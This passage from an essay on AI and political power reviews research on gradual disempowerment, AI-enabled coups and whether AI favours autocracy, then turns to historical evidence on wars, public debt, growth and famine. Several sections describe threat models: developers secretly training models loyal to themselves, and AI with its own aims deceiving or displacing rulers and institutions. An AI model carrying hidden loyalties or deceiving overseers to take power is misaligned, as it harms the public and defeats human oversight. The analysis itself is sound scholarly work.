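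For existing democracies, the model's most important assumption is that nobody can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that people are harder to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. Much of that difficulty comes from strikes, riots and officials who refuse to cooperate. AI could reduce all of these, which would make it easier to take the vote away from people who have it, as well as less necessary to give it to people who don't.

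### Gradual disempowerment

Ordinary people could also lose power without a coup or a cancelled election. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people influence the state partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the state cannot function without them. It needs people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and apply the law. Even a totalitarian state has to avoid mistreating the families its soldiers come from. Kulveit and colleagues think the state's dependence on people may give them more influence than voting does, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

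Each step in replacing people with AI would have a good reason. A country whose rivals automate their defence and administration will feel it has to do the same. AI officials are cheaper and can work at night. If the government can control them, they also don't take bribes or build their own power bases. Services might improve and crime might fall. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant. Eventually the government could ignore the public with few consequences for itself.

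This can happen even if every AI system obeys. A tax system that collects revenue well and a police system that prevents riots well would both be doing what their operators asked, so making each system obedient would not solve the problem.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work and could not fight a war, yet elected governments spend heavily on them because they vote. This suggests that voting can protect people whose labour the state does not need. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old and would object if the government abolished pensions. No country has yet consisted almost entirely of people whose work nobody needed.

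### Would taxing AI create a rentier state?

A rentier state lives on outside income, such as oil sales, and so depends little on its citizens' work or taxes. Its rulers can use this income to buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to treat its citizens in a similar way.

Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison with rentier states. They point out that Hazem Beblawi, the economist Kulveit and colleagues cite, used the term only for states whose income comes from abroad and involves few people in its collection. The typical Gulf government owns the oil, so it doesn't need taxes to capture its value. If citizens own the AI, the government has to tax them, and they could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike. Goldstein and Salib also cite Norway, whose government stays responsive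 despite its oil because it depends on votes and on private companies' help with extraction.

They are right about the definition, but where the money comes from matters less than how many people can withhold it. Suppose the state raises its budget of 1,000 from ten AI companies that pay 100 each. Each company can bargain with the government, which would lose a tenth of its budget if that company stopped paying. The 10,000 residents who live on payments from the state have nothing to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues add that the state would gain power over these residents, since it could stop their payments.

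Goldstein and Salib therefore ask who would own the AI, a question they think Kulveit and colleagues give too little attention. The government might own a single dominant system, a handful of companies might compete, most people might own cheap models that are nearly as good as the best, or AI agents might own themselves and sell their labour. They argue that redistribution would spread ownership, because people who receive money can buy shares in AI. Even if one company owned all the AI, voters would outnumber shareholders and could vote to tax the company, regulate it or take it over.

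Redistribution is supposed to preserve voters' political power, but they can win it only while votes still decide what happens. A government that took over the AI company might also keep the AI instead of sharing it out. It would then be in the position of a Gulf monarchy, with an asset that could pay for everything. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, so its example gives some hope for today's democracies but very little for countries where a ruling party would own the AI from the start.

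### Coups and superintelligence

In the pessimists' faster scenario, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes, someone seizes power with an obedient army of drones and robots. In the past, people who tried to seize power needed thousands of others to cooperate. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

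Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in a 2025 report, *AI-enabled coups*. They describe three routes to a coup, all of which are possible in a democracy. A head of government could order military AI to obey them personally. Developers could secretly train a model to serve them, and its loyalty could pass unnoticed into later models and from there into the army. A company could also reserve its best systems for its own executives, who could use them to plan a coup while nobody outside had anything comparable for defence.

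In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (April 2026), Dickens argues that superintelligence would produce something close to a global dictatorship, even if a democracy built it and it did exactly what its operators wanted. In his view, liberal democracy depends on a balance in which no single bad actor can do too much damage. As an example of how that balance could fail, he describes an agency director who keeps control of the first superintelligence in defiance of the legislature. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly concludes that the United States would probably not preserve its liberal democracy by winning a race to superintelligence.

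Dickens allows for two ways out. One is that AI progresses slowly and control of it is widely shared. He thinks this is unlikely, because the best models need supercomputers, developers want to keep those models to themselves, and giving them to everyone would make misuse easier. The other is a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses orders to violate people's liberties. *The Manhattan Trap* compares this to wanting soldiers who refuse illegal orders. But if nobody can order an AI to abandon democracy, nobody can correct it if its designers made a mistake. Such an AI might also prevent people from replacing democracy with something better.

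Commenters on Dickens's essay dispute that military superiority would lead to political control. One expects a messy struggle because dozens of developers in rival countries are racing. That would make a world dictatorship less likely, but it would not protect people from their own governments. Even if several rival powers kept one another in check, each could still be ruled without domestic checks by the person who controls its AI.

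The same commenter notes that the United States had overwhelming force in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not set up stable governments there. But American soldiers were dying, American voters grew tired of the wars, and the new governments needed local police and officials who would work for them. These problems weaken the comparison, because a ruler with enough capable and obedient AI would have none of them. The commenter also points out that the United States did not take over the world when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949. This comparison has a similar weakness, because nuclear weapons cannot replace the people who collect taxes or arrest judges.

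Two other replies are more persuasive, at least for the early stages. People inside an organisation that is plotting a coup have their own interests and consciences, and some of them may leak the plan or sabotage it. And even a very clever AI in a data centre needs electricity and staff from the country around it, so a government could cut off the power to a rebellious company. But that doesn't help if the head of government is planning the coup, and Dickens thinks the government would probably seize the first superintelligence from a private company.

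So his conclusion follows if one group gets a system that can replace both soldiers and administrators before anyone else can respond. A large lead in intelligence alone isn't enough, because if the system could win a war but not run a country, its owner would still need a great many people to run it.

### AI subordinates as a threat to the ruler

All these arguments for concentration assume that AI does what somebody tells it to. Harari assumed the same in 2018, when he wrote that people should fear AI because it would probably always obey its human masters. He has since changed his emphasis, and in a later interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by AI. In a dictatorship, an AI might only have to manipulate one person, while an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might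 still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups.

Autocrats have faced this danger from human deputies since at least the Roman emperors, but they could set one deputy against another. AI might be worse. If copies of one model run the army, the police and the tax office and have aims of their own, then in the terms of selectorate theory the ruler's winning coalition has in effect one member, which the ruler cannot dismiss and which can demand almost anything. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents with little wealth might demand a share of tax revenue, as the poor once did.

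In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch adds that AI agents, besides being impossible to punish, can copy themselves or move abroad. They can only imitate the loyalty and sense of honour that such states try to instil in their servants. Automation would also leave these states with many unemployed and discontented citizens, which is dangerous for governments that justify their rule by economic growth.

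The point about loyalty is less convincing than the others. A ruler does not need a guard to be sincere if the guard reliably follows orders, and a missile flies towards its target without any threat of punishment. Veitch is right only if developers cannot train AI to obey, because otherwise it makes no difference that they cannot punish it. Recorded cases of AI agents disobeying instructions show that developers have not fully succeeded yet. Veitch is just as doubtful that democracies can control AI, so his argument does not show that they would have an advantage over autocracies.

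Harari's argument favours democracies as long as their institutions remain separate. If the president, judges and newspaper editors all took advice from copies of one model, an AI with its own aims could overcome them all at once.

A ruler who relies on AI is probably most at risk of losing power to it just after a coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who seize power with AI have to trust it completely, because they cannot easily use other humans to check it when most would oppose what they were doing. A would-be dictator might therefore hand power to the AI by accident. This risk could deter a careful plotter, but one who wrongly believed the AI was obedient would go ahead.

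### Whom the AI obeys

Which political system gains from obedient AI depends partly on whom the AI obeys, which could be a president, a company, a court or the person who typed the question. The table shows what the arguments imply in each case.

| Whom AI systems obey | Likely effect in an autocracy | Likely effect in a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| The head of government | The ruler needs fewer supporters and has less to fear from revolt | A leader who loses an election could stay in office |
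| The company that built them | The ruler depends on the company, which may be foreign | The company can bargain with the government or overthrow it |
| The constitution and the courts | Little changes if the ruler writes the laws and appoints the judges | Elections keep their force, even against the leader |
| Their individual users | Citizens can organise more easily, so the ruler has reason to restrict access | Power stays spread out, and so do dangerous abilities |
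| Nobody | An AI may need to deceive or displace only one person | An AI has more institutions to get past, if they do not all rely on it |

Von Knebel's military path to dictatorship and the selectorate example in which the coalition shrinks to 20 both belong in the first row. Dickens's argument fits either of the first two rows, because it requires only that some small group is in control. Gradual disempowerment can happen in any of the first four, because it depends on people becoming unnecessary, not on who gives the orders. Harari's later argument applies only in the last row.

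The third row is the most favourable to pluralistic systems, but achieving it would take more than a line in a model's instructions. When a president and a court disagree about what the constitution requires, the AI has to follow one of them, and somebody has to decide in advance which. The AI's developer must also be unable to change that decision secretly. If a few engineers can retrain the system overnight, they could make an army that had obeyed the constitution obey them instead.

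## Historical evidence on cooperation: wars, alliances and public debt

Without AI, rulers have needed the cooperation of soldiers, allies and lenders to fight wars. Pluralistic states seem to have been unusually good at getting it, and political scientists have tried to measure this advantage by counting which states won their wars.

### Do democracies win more wars?

David Lake's *Powerful Pacifists* (1992) reported that democracies tend to win wars against autocracies. Reiter and Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002) found that democracies had won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. Both works use a standard list of wars and the Polity index, which rates governments from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Lake looks at wars involving a state that scores at least 6, the usual threshold for a democracy. Reiter and Stam look at most wars in which one side was more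 democratic than the other, so some of their winners are mild autocracies that beat harsher ones.

In *Democracy and Victory*, Desch (2002) applied both methods to updated data, leaving out draws. He then removed the wars he considered unfair tests because one side was more than twice as strong, an autocratic ally supplied most of the democratic side's strength, or one side had far more at stake.

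| Wars counted | Wars with a winner | Won by the democracy or the more democratic side |
|---|---|---|
| Lake's method | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| Reiter and Stam's method | 51 | 36 (71%) |
| Desch's "fair fights", all states | 21 | 12 (57%) |
| Desch's "fair fights", clear democracies only | 9 | 6 (67%) |

Twenty-one wars are too few to support Desch's conclusion that regime type hardly matters. If both sides had an even chance in each war, the more democratic side would win at least 12 of 21 about a third of the time. If its true chance were 71%, it would still win 12 or fewer about 13% of the time. Desch's statistical model also uses too few cases. When he cuts the data from 197 entries (one for each country in each war) to 34, the coefficient for democracy stays at 0.036 but the uncertainty grows. In Choi, Lake and colleagues' exchange with Desch (2003), also titled *Democracy and Victory*, Reiter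 and Stam objected that dropping so many cases had skewed his results.

Desch's stronger argument is that the winners had other things in common that could explain their success. Britain, Israel and the United States make up about 56% of the entries for highly democratic states in Reiter and Stam's data, and 75% of those states' wins. Rich, well-educated countries that are hard to invade may be more likely both to become democracies and to win wars. By Desch's count, Britain has won 35 of its 43 wars since 1648, many of them before most British men could vote, while France has won 18 of 31. But Britain's parliament had firm control over taxes from 1689, so for most of that time the country divided power without being a democracy. Its record suggests that victory didn't require mass voting, but it doesn't show that checks on the ruler were useless.

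### Choosing winnable wars

Reiter and Stam's main explanation is that democracies avoid starting wars they might lose. Voters tend to remove a leader who starts a losing war, and a free press and candid generals make it easier to recognise such a war in advance. An autocrat who loses can often use repression to stay in power.

Desch replies that autocrats who do fall often face exile, prison or death, so they have just as much reason to be careful. He adds that a country that fought only easy wars should fight fewer wars overall, yet democracies go to war at least as often as other states. In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Reiter (2010) cites Hein Goemans's later finding that elected leaders who lose wars also run a higher risk of illegal removal and the punishments that follow it. Reiter also cites evidence that democracies become more likely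 to start a conflict as the balance of power shifts in their favour.

The two sides of this debate sometimes disagree about who won a war. Desch counts Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon as a draw, whereas Reiter counts it as a victory because he asks which army better achieved its operational goals. Reiter notes that Germany's conquests of Poland, Norway and France would count as defeats if the standard were long-term benefit. He concedes that the Lebanon war exposed a gap in his theory, since civilian leaders who knew little about military affairs relied uncritically on their generals. Secret planning is another gap, because it prevents public debate about the war.

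In Reiter and Stam's fullest model, as Desch reproduces it, the coefficients for democracy are nearly equal for countries that start wars (0.068) and countries that are attacked (0.064). This fits badly with the theory that democracies win because they choose their wars carefully, which predicts a much larger benefit for countries that start wars. Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004) suggests a possible reason, that a country under attack also has a choice because it can give in. The result could also mean that democracies fight better.

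In the same model, democracy has a large effect: moving ten steps towards democracy on a 21-point scale would add very roughly 27 percentage points to an attacker's chance of winning. Desch uses the model to argue that this effect is tiny compared with that of terrain or military strength. His comparison is misleading because it uses one step on the democracy scale but a full unit of military strength, a change so large that its calculated effect on the chance of winning exceeds 100 percentage points.

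Automated forces (drones, robots and AI command systems that do the work of soldiers) could make elected leaders less careful about going to war. Reiter cites several studies that found public support for a war falls as casualties rise. A country that fights with machines loses fewer of its own people, though voters would still dislike defeat, so some restraint would remain. AI might also give autocrats the frank military forecasts that frightened generals withhold. It is unclear how much that would help, because even people who want the truth forecast wars badly. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley 2010) reports that before the 1991 Gulf War, the best estimate of American losses was three times too high, and most estimates were more than ten times too high.

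### Better soldiers

Reiter and Stam also argue that people used to making their own decisions show more initiative in battle. A related argument is that enemy troops surrender more readily to democracies because democracies treat prisoners better.

Biddle and Long tested whether democracy itself produces better armies. From a US Army database of 381 battles since 1900, they used the 223 with enough information and calculated the ratio of the attacker's casualties to the defender's. At first, more democratic attackers did better. Biddle and Long then added the two sides' levels of schooling, recent coups and main religions, a crude measure of culture. The share of the variation that the model explained rose from 4% to 42%. With these factors held constant, more democratic attackers did worse.

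That reversal depends heavily on the measure of culture. Without that measure, democracy has no clear effect. The two most influential cultural pairings are the United States against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and Israel against its Arab opponents. Biddle and Long accept that something other than culture may have set those countries apart. They also say their results could support either side. Democracy may strengthen armies indirectly by leading to better schools and fewer coups. But if educated and stable countries are simply more likely to become democracies, democracy may do nothing for their armies.

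Beckley thinks the missing factor is economic development. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more developed side consistently fought better, soldier for soldier. Once he accounts for development, culture and schooling no longer matter, and democracy again seems to make armies fight worse. So the evidence that democracies fight better because they are democracies is fairly weak, and any advantage they would lose through automation may be smaller than von Knebel supposes.

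If machines did the fighting, any advantage from soldiers' initiative would shrink. So would the benefit of treating prisoners well, because there would be fewer enemy soldiers to encourage to surrender.

The larger change may be in how autocrats guard against coups. A ruler who fears the army often purges officers, promotes them for loyalty, moves commanders around and stops units from talking to one another. Biddle and Long describe how these precautions make an army worse at fighting. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports supporting research by Vipin Narang and Caitlin Talmadge, who found that armies with a larger role in internal affairs were more likely to lose wars. An autocrat with reliably obedient machines could stop weakening the army in this way, which would remove a handicap that most democracies never had. But a ruler who did not trust the machines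 might take similar precautions with them, such as keeping rival AI systems and barring them from sharing data.

### Resources and allies

Lake attributes democracies' success in war partly to wealth. He argues that governments try to extract extra income from their people, and that democratic governments can extract less, which leaves their economies richer. Reiter and Stam disagree, having found that neither greater wealth nor devoting a larger share of the economy to war explained why democracies won. Desch adds that there is more evidence that wealth leads to democracy than the reverse.

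Reiter and Stam also reject the idea that democracies win wars because other democracies help them. Alliances made up only of democracies have been rare. Desch cites about 3% of all alliances between 1920 and 1939 and 11% between 1946 and 1965. In the data he uses, only one such alliance won a war, when Britain, France and Israel defeated Egypt in 1956. The United States then made Israel give back the territory it had taken.

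In a 2003 reply to Desch, Ajin Choi presented evidence that democratic allies do improve the chance of victory. She gives two reasons. A democracy usually needs several institutions to agree before it can change course, so it is harder for it to abandon an ally. Its politics are also more open, so allies can see a change coming. Both reasons could apply to a democracy in a mixed alliance, so Choi could be right even though purely democratic alliances are rare.

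AI could strengthen or weaken alliances. A country with an automated army needs fewer foreign troops, but it may need foreign suppliers more, since the most advanced chips currently depend on firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Choi's reasons for trusting democratic allies also depend on who commands the automated army. If a president could deploy or withdraw it without anyone else's approval, allies would have less reason to trust the country's promises, however democratic its elections were.

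### Cheap credit in long rivalries

In *The Democratic Advantage* (2003), Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast argue that liberal states win rivalries lasting decades because they can borrow more cheaply. They list four such rivalries, all won by the liberal side: the Dutch against Spain; Britain against France from 1689 to 1815; Britain, France and the United States against Germany; and the United States against the Soviet Union.

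A king who borrows for a war may later refuse to repay, and his lenders can do little about it. As a result, they charge high interest or don't lend at all. If the government needs the consent of a parliament in which lenders have influence, the lenders can punish a default, so they lend more and charge less. North and Weingast studied the revolution of 1688, which made England's parliament more powerful than the king. According to Broadstreet's *How Did Democracy Emerge?*, they found that lending boomed afterwards and interest rates fell.

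According to MR Online, the British government borrowed at 3% or 4% a year during the 18th century, while French kings, who often broke their promises to lenders, paid 6% or more. A government with £1 million a year to spend on interest could carry a debt of £25 million to £33 million at the British rates but less than £17 million at the French rates. Britain could therefore pay for a much larger war out of the same taxes.

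Borrowing also spreads the cost of a war over time, which economists call tax smoothing. If a war costs 20% of national income a year for five years, a government that pays for it from taxes has to take an extra fifth of everyone's income during the war, which could wreck the economy that supports the army. A government that borrows the money ends up owing about a year's national income, on which the interest would be 3% or 4% of national income a year at British rates and 6% at French ones.

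Britain lost the American War of Independence despite its good credit, and France fought on the winning side. But the war added to debts that the French crown could not manage, and in 1788 the king had to summon the Estates-General, a national assembly, to deal with them. The French Revolution began in 1789.

Other scholars doubt that a parliament alone explains cheap credit. Most members of the English parliament after 1688 were landowners, who could have cut their own taxes by refusing to repay the London financiers. David Stasavage's *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015) draws on seven centuries of European history and finds that it matters who controls the institutions. Poast's *Central Banks at War* (2015) attributes cheap credit mainly to central banks, which lent to governments and managed their debts, and which autocracies can also set up.

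Evidence from poorer countries also fits the theory poorly. The political scientist Sebastian Saiegh, whose work Kalyanpur describes on his blog, found that democracies in the developing world were more likely than autocracies to reschedule their debts and did not pay systematically lower interest rates. One likely reason is that many of their lenders live abroad. Voters have little reason to punish a government for defaulting on foreigners, and may reward it. Schultz and Weingast's mechanism works best when the lenders are citizens with political influence.

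### How much do the four rivalries prove?

If each side had an even chance, a given side would win all four rivalries one time in 16, so four wins are suggestive but not overwhelming evidence. The cases also aren't independent, since Britain and the United States each appear in two of them.

The choice of cases also favours the theory, because liberal states that lose quickly never get into a long rivalry. In the spring of 1940, Germany defeated France, Belgium and the Netherlands and drove the British army off the continent, although by Desch's figures it had slightly fewer soldiers than its opponents and made less iron and steel. Britain could go on fighting partly because it was an island. Democratic Athens lost to Sparta after more than twenty years of war. Poland had elected kings and a parliament in which a single member could block a law, and in 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided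 up what was left of the country. Poland may support the theory a little, because a parliament that can't agree on taxes can't offer lenders much security.

The victory over Germany is the weakest of the four cases. For most of the war, about 85% of the German army was on the eastern front, where it suffered about 75% of its casualties. The Soviet Union, which did most of this fighting, was at least as autocratic as Germany. The United States used its credit to send the Soviet army around $11 billion worth of trucks, food and other supplies, so cheap borrowing contributed to the victory, but so did an autocratic government's willingness to accept enormous losses. The coalition against Napoleon also relied on autocratic powers.

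Soviet and American soldiers never fought a major battle against each other in the Cold War, and the Soviet economy had so many other problems that the effect of credit is hard to isolate. The best evidence is still Britain's long contest with France, in which a state with limited government outspent a larger rival for more than a century. That result is strong, but it covers only one pair of countries.

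### Paying for computing power

Credit could become more important if military strength comes to depend on computing power, because chips, data centres and power stations have to be financed before they produce anything. Borrowing $1 trillion for them at 6% rather than 3.5% would add $25 billion a year in interest. Private companies may do much of the borrowing, but their lenders also want courts that will enforce contracts and a government that won't seize the equipment, both of which limited government provides.

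This advantage may not be decisive. An autocracy can make state-owned banks lend to its AI projects and stop savers from moving their money abroad, so it doesn't always need savers' trust. Chips also become outdated within a few years, which makes them less suited to long-term borrowing than 18th-century warships were. If AI raised a state's income enormously, the state might not need to borrow at all. Britain's cheaper credit helped it over many wars, and such an advantage would have much less time to take effect in a race that ended in three years, although the side that could raise a huge sum at once would still benefit.

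Democracies' advantage in borrowing also depends on lenders being able to punish a government that defaults. If a president commanded an automated army that obeyed no one else, a vote in parliament might no longer protect lenders. Sensible lenders would then charge a democracy higher interest too. Automation could therefore make credible borrowing more valuable while weakening the institutions that make it credible.

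### Mass armies and the vote

The need for soldiers may also have helped to create democracies. According to studies that von Knebel reviews, rulers found it easier to raise large armies when they also extended political rights. A promise of the vote was more believable than a promise of money. Acemoglu and Robinson make the same argument about rulers who feared revolution, whereas these rulers feared a foreign army.

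The main evidence is timing, since Von Knebel reports that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Britain, for example, introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to many women, in 1918. In the United States, opponents of sending 18-year-olds to Vietnam without a vote helped get the voting age lowered from 21 to 18 in 1971.

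But timing can't show why the laws passed. Wars also bring down governments and frighten elites, as happened across central Europe in 1918. Britain had no conscription when it extended the vote in the 19th century. Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that the extra interest investors demanded on British government debt fell sharply as reform moved forward, which suggests they saw extending the vote as stabilizing. This fits the view that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution better than the view that they needed soldiers.

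Some rulers raised mass armies without sharing power. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906, and the Soviet Union later raised one of the largest armies in history without free elections. Desch points out that nationalism strengthened armies under the Prussian and Spanish monarchies in the war against Napoleon, as it had in revolutionary France. Governments could raise soldiers by extending the vote, but also by appealing to patriotism or using force. The need for soldiers probably sped up democratisation in some countries without being its main cause everywhere.

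Automated forces would remove much of this pressure. Von Knebel doubts that drones will replace all human soldiers in the near term, but a government doesn't need a mass army if a few thousand technicians can run its forces. Autocracies that have never granted free elections would then have one less reason to grant them.

For countries that already have elections, recent history is more reassuring. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. But both countries still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, and still needed volunteers for their armed forces. The end of conscription shows that democracy can survive when a state stops depending on its people in one way, but not whether it could survive if the state stopped depending on them in every way at once.

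## Historical evidence on adaptability: growth, innovation and the correction of mistakes

Major wars are rare, but states compete economically constantly, and the one that grows faster can eventually afford the larger army. Growth depends partly on how well a country adopts new technology and how soon it drops policies that fail, and pluralistic states supposedly do both better.

### Does democracy make countries richer?

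Much of the debate is about one estimate, from *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019). The paper covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. It estimates that 25 years after a lasting transition, a country's GDP per head (annual economic output divided by population) is about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been.

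Democracies were richer to begin with, so Acemoglu and colleagues compared each country with its own past. But incomes tend to dip just before a transition to democracy. If income falls from 100 to 95 and then returns to 100 under the new government, the recovery looks like an effect of democracy in a simple before-and-after comparison, even though it might have happened anyway. They therefore included each country's GDP from the previous four years in their model. In effect, they compared countries that democratised after a slump with countries that had a similar slump and stayed autocratic.

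They then tried two other methods, and both gave long-run gains of 20% or more. The first gave more weight to autocracies whose recent GDP made them look likely to democratise. The second used only the part of each country's political change that followed a regional wave, because a neighbour's revolution probably has little to do with a country's own economic prospects.

The main criticism is that all three methods assume democracy has the same effect in every country. In *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, Eberhardt (2019) showed that the estimate from regional waves was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after he removed Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, which made up less than 1% of the data. The estimate from the basic model was more robust. When Eberhardt (2022) let the effect differ between countries in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity,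 and Robustness*, the average gain fell to about 10%, but it stayed statistically significant until he dropped at least a third of the data.

*The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found even smaller gains. In these models, the long-run effect is the first-year effect divided by (1 − persistence), where persistence is roughly the share of an income gain that lasts into the next year.

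| Model | First-year effect | Persistence | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 0.79% | 0.963 | 21% |
| Countries may follow different trends | 0.95% | 0.836 | 6% |
| They may also return to their trends at different speeds | 1.29% | 0.782 | 6% |
| Democracy's effect may differ too (only the 73 countries that changed regime) | 1.50% | 0.652 | 4% |

The models give similar estimates for the first year but differ on whether the gains keep accumulating for decades. Pesaran and Smith show mathematically that if countries follow different trends, a model that ignores this overestimates persistence, so the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth. But these lower estimates are imprecise; the third row, for example, is compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of about 12%.

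A gain of 10% over 25 years is less than 0.4% a year, while China's economy grew by more than 9% a year for three decades after 1978. Even if democracy helps the average country, the effect is far too small to stop a well-run autocracy from catching up with a badly run democracy.

Some evidence from this century suggests instead that democracy slows growth. *The Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021) estimates that between 2001 and 2019, an increase in democracy about as large as the difference between Mozambique and Mexico reduced a country's growth by about two percentage points a year. To isolate democracy's effect, Narita and Sudo used features of colonial history that still predict how democratic a country is, such as how many European settlers died of disease. But colonial history also shaped languages, trade links and much else that affects growth, as they partly concede. Their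 estimate implies that the political difference between the United States and China would account for six percentage points of growth a year, which is hard to believe. They also found no such pattern in the 1980s and 1990s, so the result may reflect an unusual period in which China and other poor countries were catching up.

*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) suggests that dividing countries only into democracies and autocracies is misleading. It adds a third group, hybrid regimes, which combine some democratic institutions with weak checks on the ruler. In data on about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, hybrids had GDP per head about 20% below that of both full democracies and full autocracies. If that is right, a half-finished transition can leave a country poorer, and a stable autocracy has no economic reason to begin one unless it expects to finish it.

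Democracy's advantage is clearer in avoiding disasters. Stats and Society's *The quiet vindication of Fukuyama* reports that the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen found, in more than two centuries of data, that growth rates vary about 1.6 times as much in autocracies as in democracies. Autocracies produce more economic miracles, but also far more collapses.

### Do free societies innovate more?

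The philosopher Karl Popper argued that knowledge grows through criticism, which free societies tolerate better. The claim that democracies therefore innovate more is called the Popper hypothesis.

*The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested whether democracy increases innovation, measured by patent and trademark applications, in 132 countries between 1980 and 2017. It found that autocracies were generally less innovative, though the size of the difference depended on a country's wealth and trade. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) also used worldwide data, and found that democracies innovated more but that becoming a democracy did not make a country more innovative. A 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, cited by von Knebel, found that democracy had little effect on innovation in developing countries.

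These results differ partly because the researchers studied different countries. Most companies in a poor country adopt technology that others invented, which they can do under almost any government. Rui Tang and Shiping Tang, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Is innovation democracy's unique advantage?* (2018), argue that democracy helps growth indirectly, because liberty encourages innovation. They say this matters most once a country must grow by inventing things. A sample of developing countries would miss most of any such effect.

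Trademarks and patent applications are also poor measures of innovation, because a trademark can protect a new name for an old product and a patent application may describe something worthless. Wang and colleagues used a technique from the same family as one that Acemoglu and colleagues had used to study growth. Eberhardt found that those growth results typically lost statistical significance when he dropped about 5% of the data. Gao and colleagues' negative result, which held for several measures of innovation, therefore deserves at least as much weight as Wang and colleagues' positive one.

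China is the hardest case for the Popper hypothesis. Its companies make most of the world's solar panels and electric-car batteries, in 2019 its space agency made the first landing on the far side of the Moon, and its best AI models are only months behind America's. It also files almost half of the world's patent applications, though that is weaker evidence because local governments long paid people to file them. This record refutes the strong claim that autocracies can only copy.

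China's rise does not refute the claim that the country would have invented more with greater freedom. Its success may also reflect its 1.4 billion people, fierce competition between companies, and many scientists who trained in freer countries. Stats and Society argues that China's rise looks less exceptional beside those of South Korea and Taiwan. That comparison does not clearly favour either political system, since South Korea and Taiwan both began their fast growth as autocracies and kept growing after they democratised.

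Studies of innovation may also need to measure academic freedom instead of political freedom. *How Academic Freedom Underpins Innovation* describes research that combined V-Dem's ratings of academic freedom with patent records. The research found that patent applications rose after scholars gained more freedom, and that citations of those patents rose later. A government can let physicists argue freely while it imprisons journalists, so if inventors need only academic freedom, an autocracy can provide it at little risk.

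### Removing a government that fails

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper thought it better to ask how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed than to ask who should rule, as philosophers had since Plato. He reasoned that any method of choosing rulers will sometimes choose badly. The political scientist Adam Przeworski later explained that the losers of an election accept the result because they expect another chance to win.

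Elections can correct mistakes even if voters are not good judges of leaders. Suppose half of all potential leaders are bad, and every four years an election removes a bad leader 70% of the time and a good one 30% of the time. In the long run, the country has a bad leader 30% of the time instead of 50%, and each bad leader lasts less than six years on average. If propaganda leaves voters equally likely to remove good and bad leaders, the country again has a bad leader 50% of the time. An autocracy in which half of all potential rulers are bad, and which is no better at choosing between them, also averages 50%, but one bad ruler may last for decades. This would help to explain why growth varies more in autocracies.

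Some direct evidence suggests that elections matter more than the rest of democracy. *Democracy in Decline* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2025) studied countries whose democracies collapsed between 1999 and 2023, and found that most of the economic damage came from the loss of free and fair elections, and much less from restrictions on speech or weaker courts. According to Democracy Journal's *The Democracy Prosperity Link*, the damage was small in the first few years and became pronounced after about two decades. Only the earliest collapses happened long enough ago to show this later damage, so the long-run estimate is uncertain. But the pattern is what we would expect from Popper's argument, because a country that loses its elections is harmed only when a government fails and nobody can remove it.

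### Famine and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. Famines are fairly easy to prevent if a government acts early, by moving grain or paying people to work. An elected government that reads about hunger in the newspapers and will soon face the voters has strong reasons to act. India's last great famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. Independent India has had severe droughts but no comparable famine. In China, tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961 while the press reported record harvests.

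Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested the mechanism within India in 2002. When crops failed, state governments gave out more food and relief where more people read newspapers. This is better evidence than the comparison with China, because all the states had the same constitution.

Critics of Sen's claim that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy point to deaths from hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can reply that neither country was a fully functioning democracy or that the death tolls were too low to count as major famines, but making such exceptions too freely would leave the claim impossible to disprove. It still holds as a strong tendency. Sen also recognised the limits of what democracy prevents. He and Jean Drèze calculated that ordinary undernourishment and disease in India caused enough deaths above China's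 normal rate to match the toll of China's Great Famine every eight years. Elections and newspapers correct sudden, visible failures much better than slow ones, partly because a starving village makes the front page and a child's death from diarrhoea does not.

### The Soviet economy

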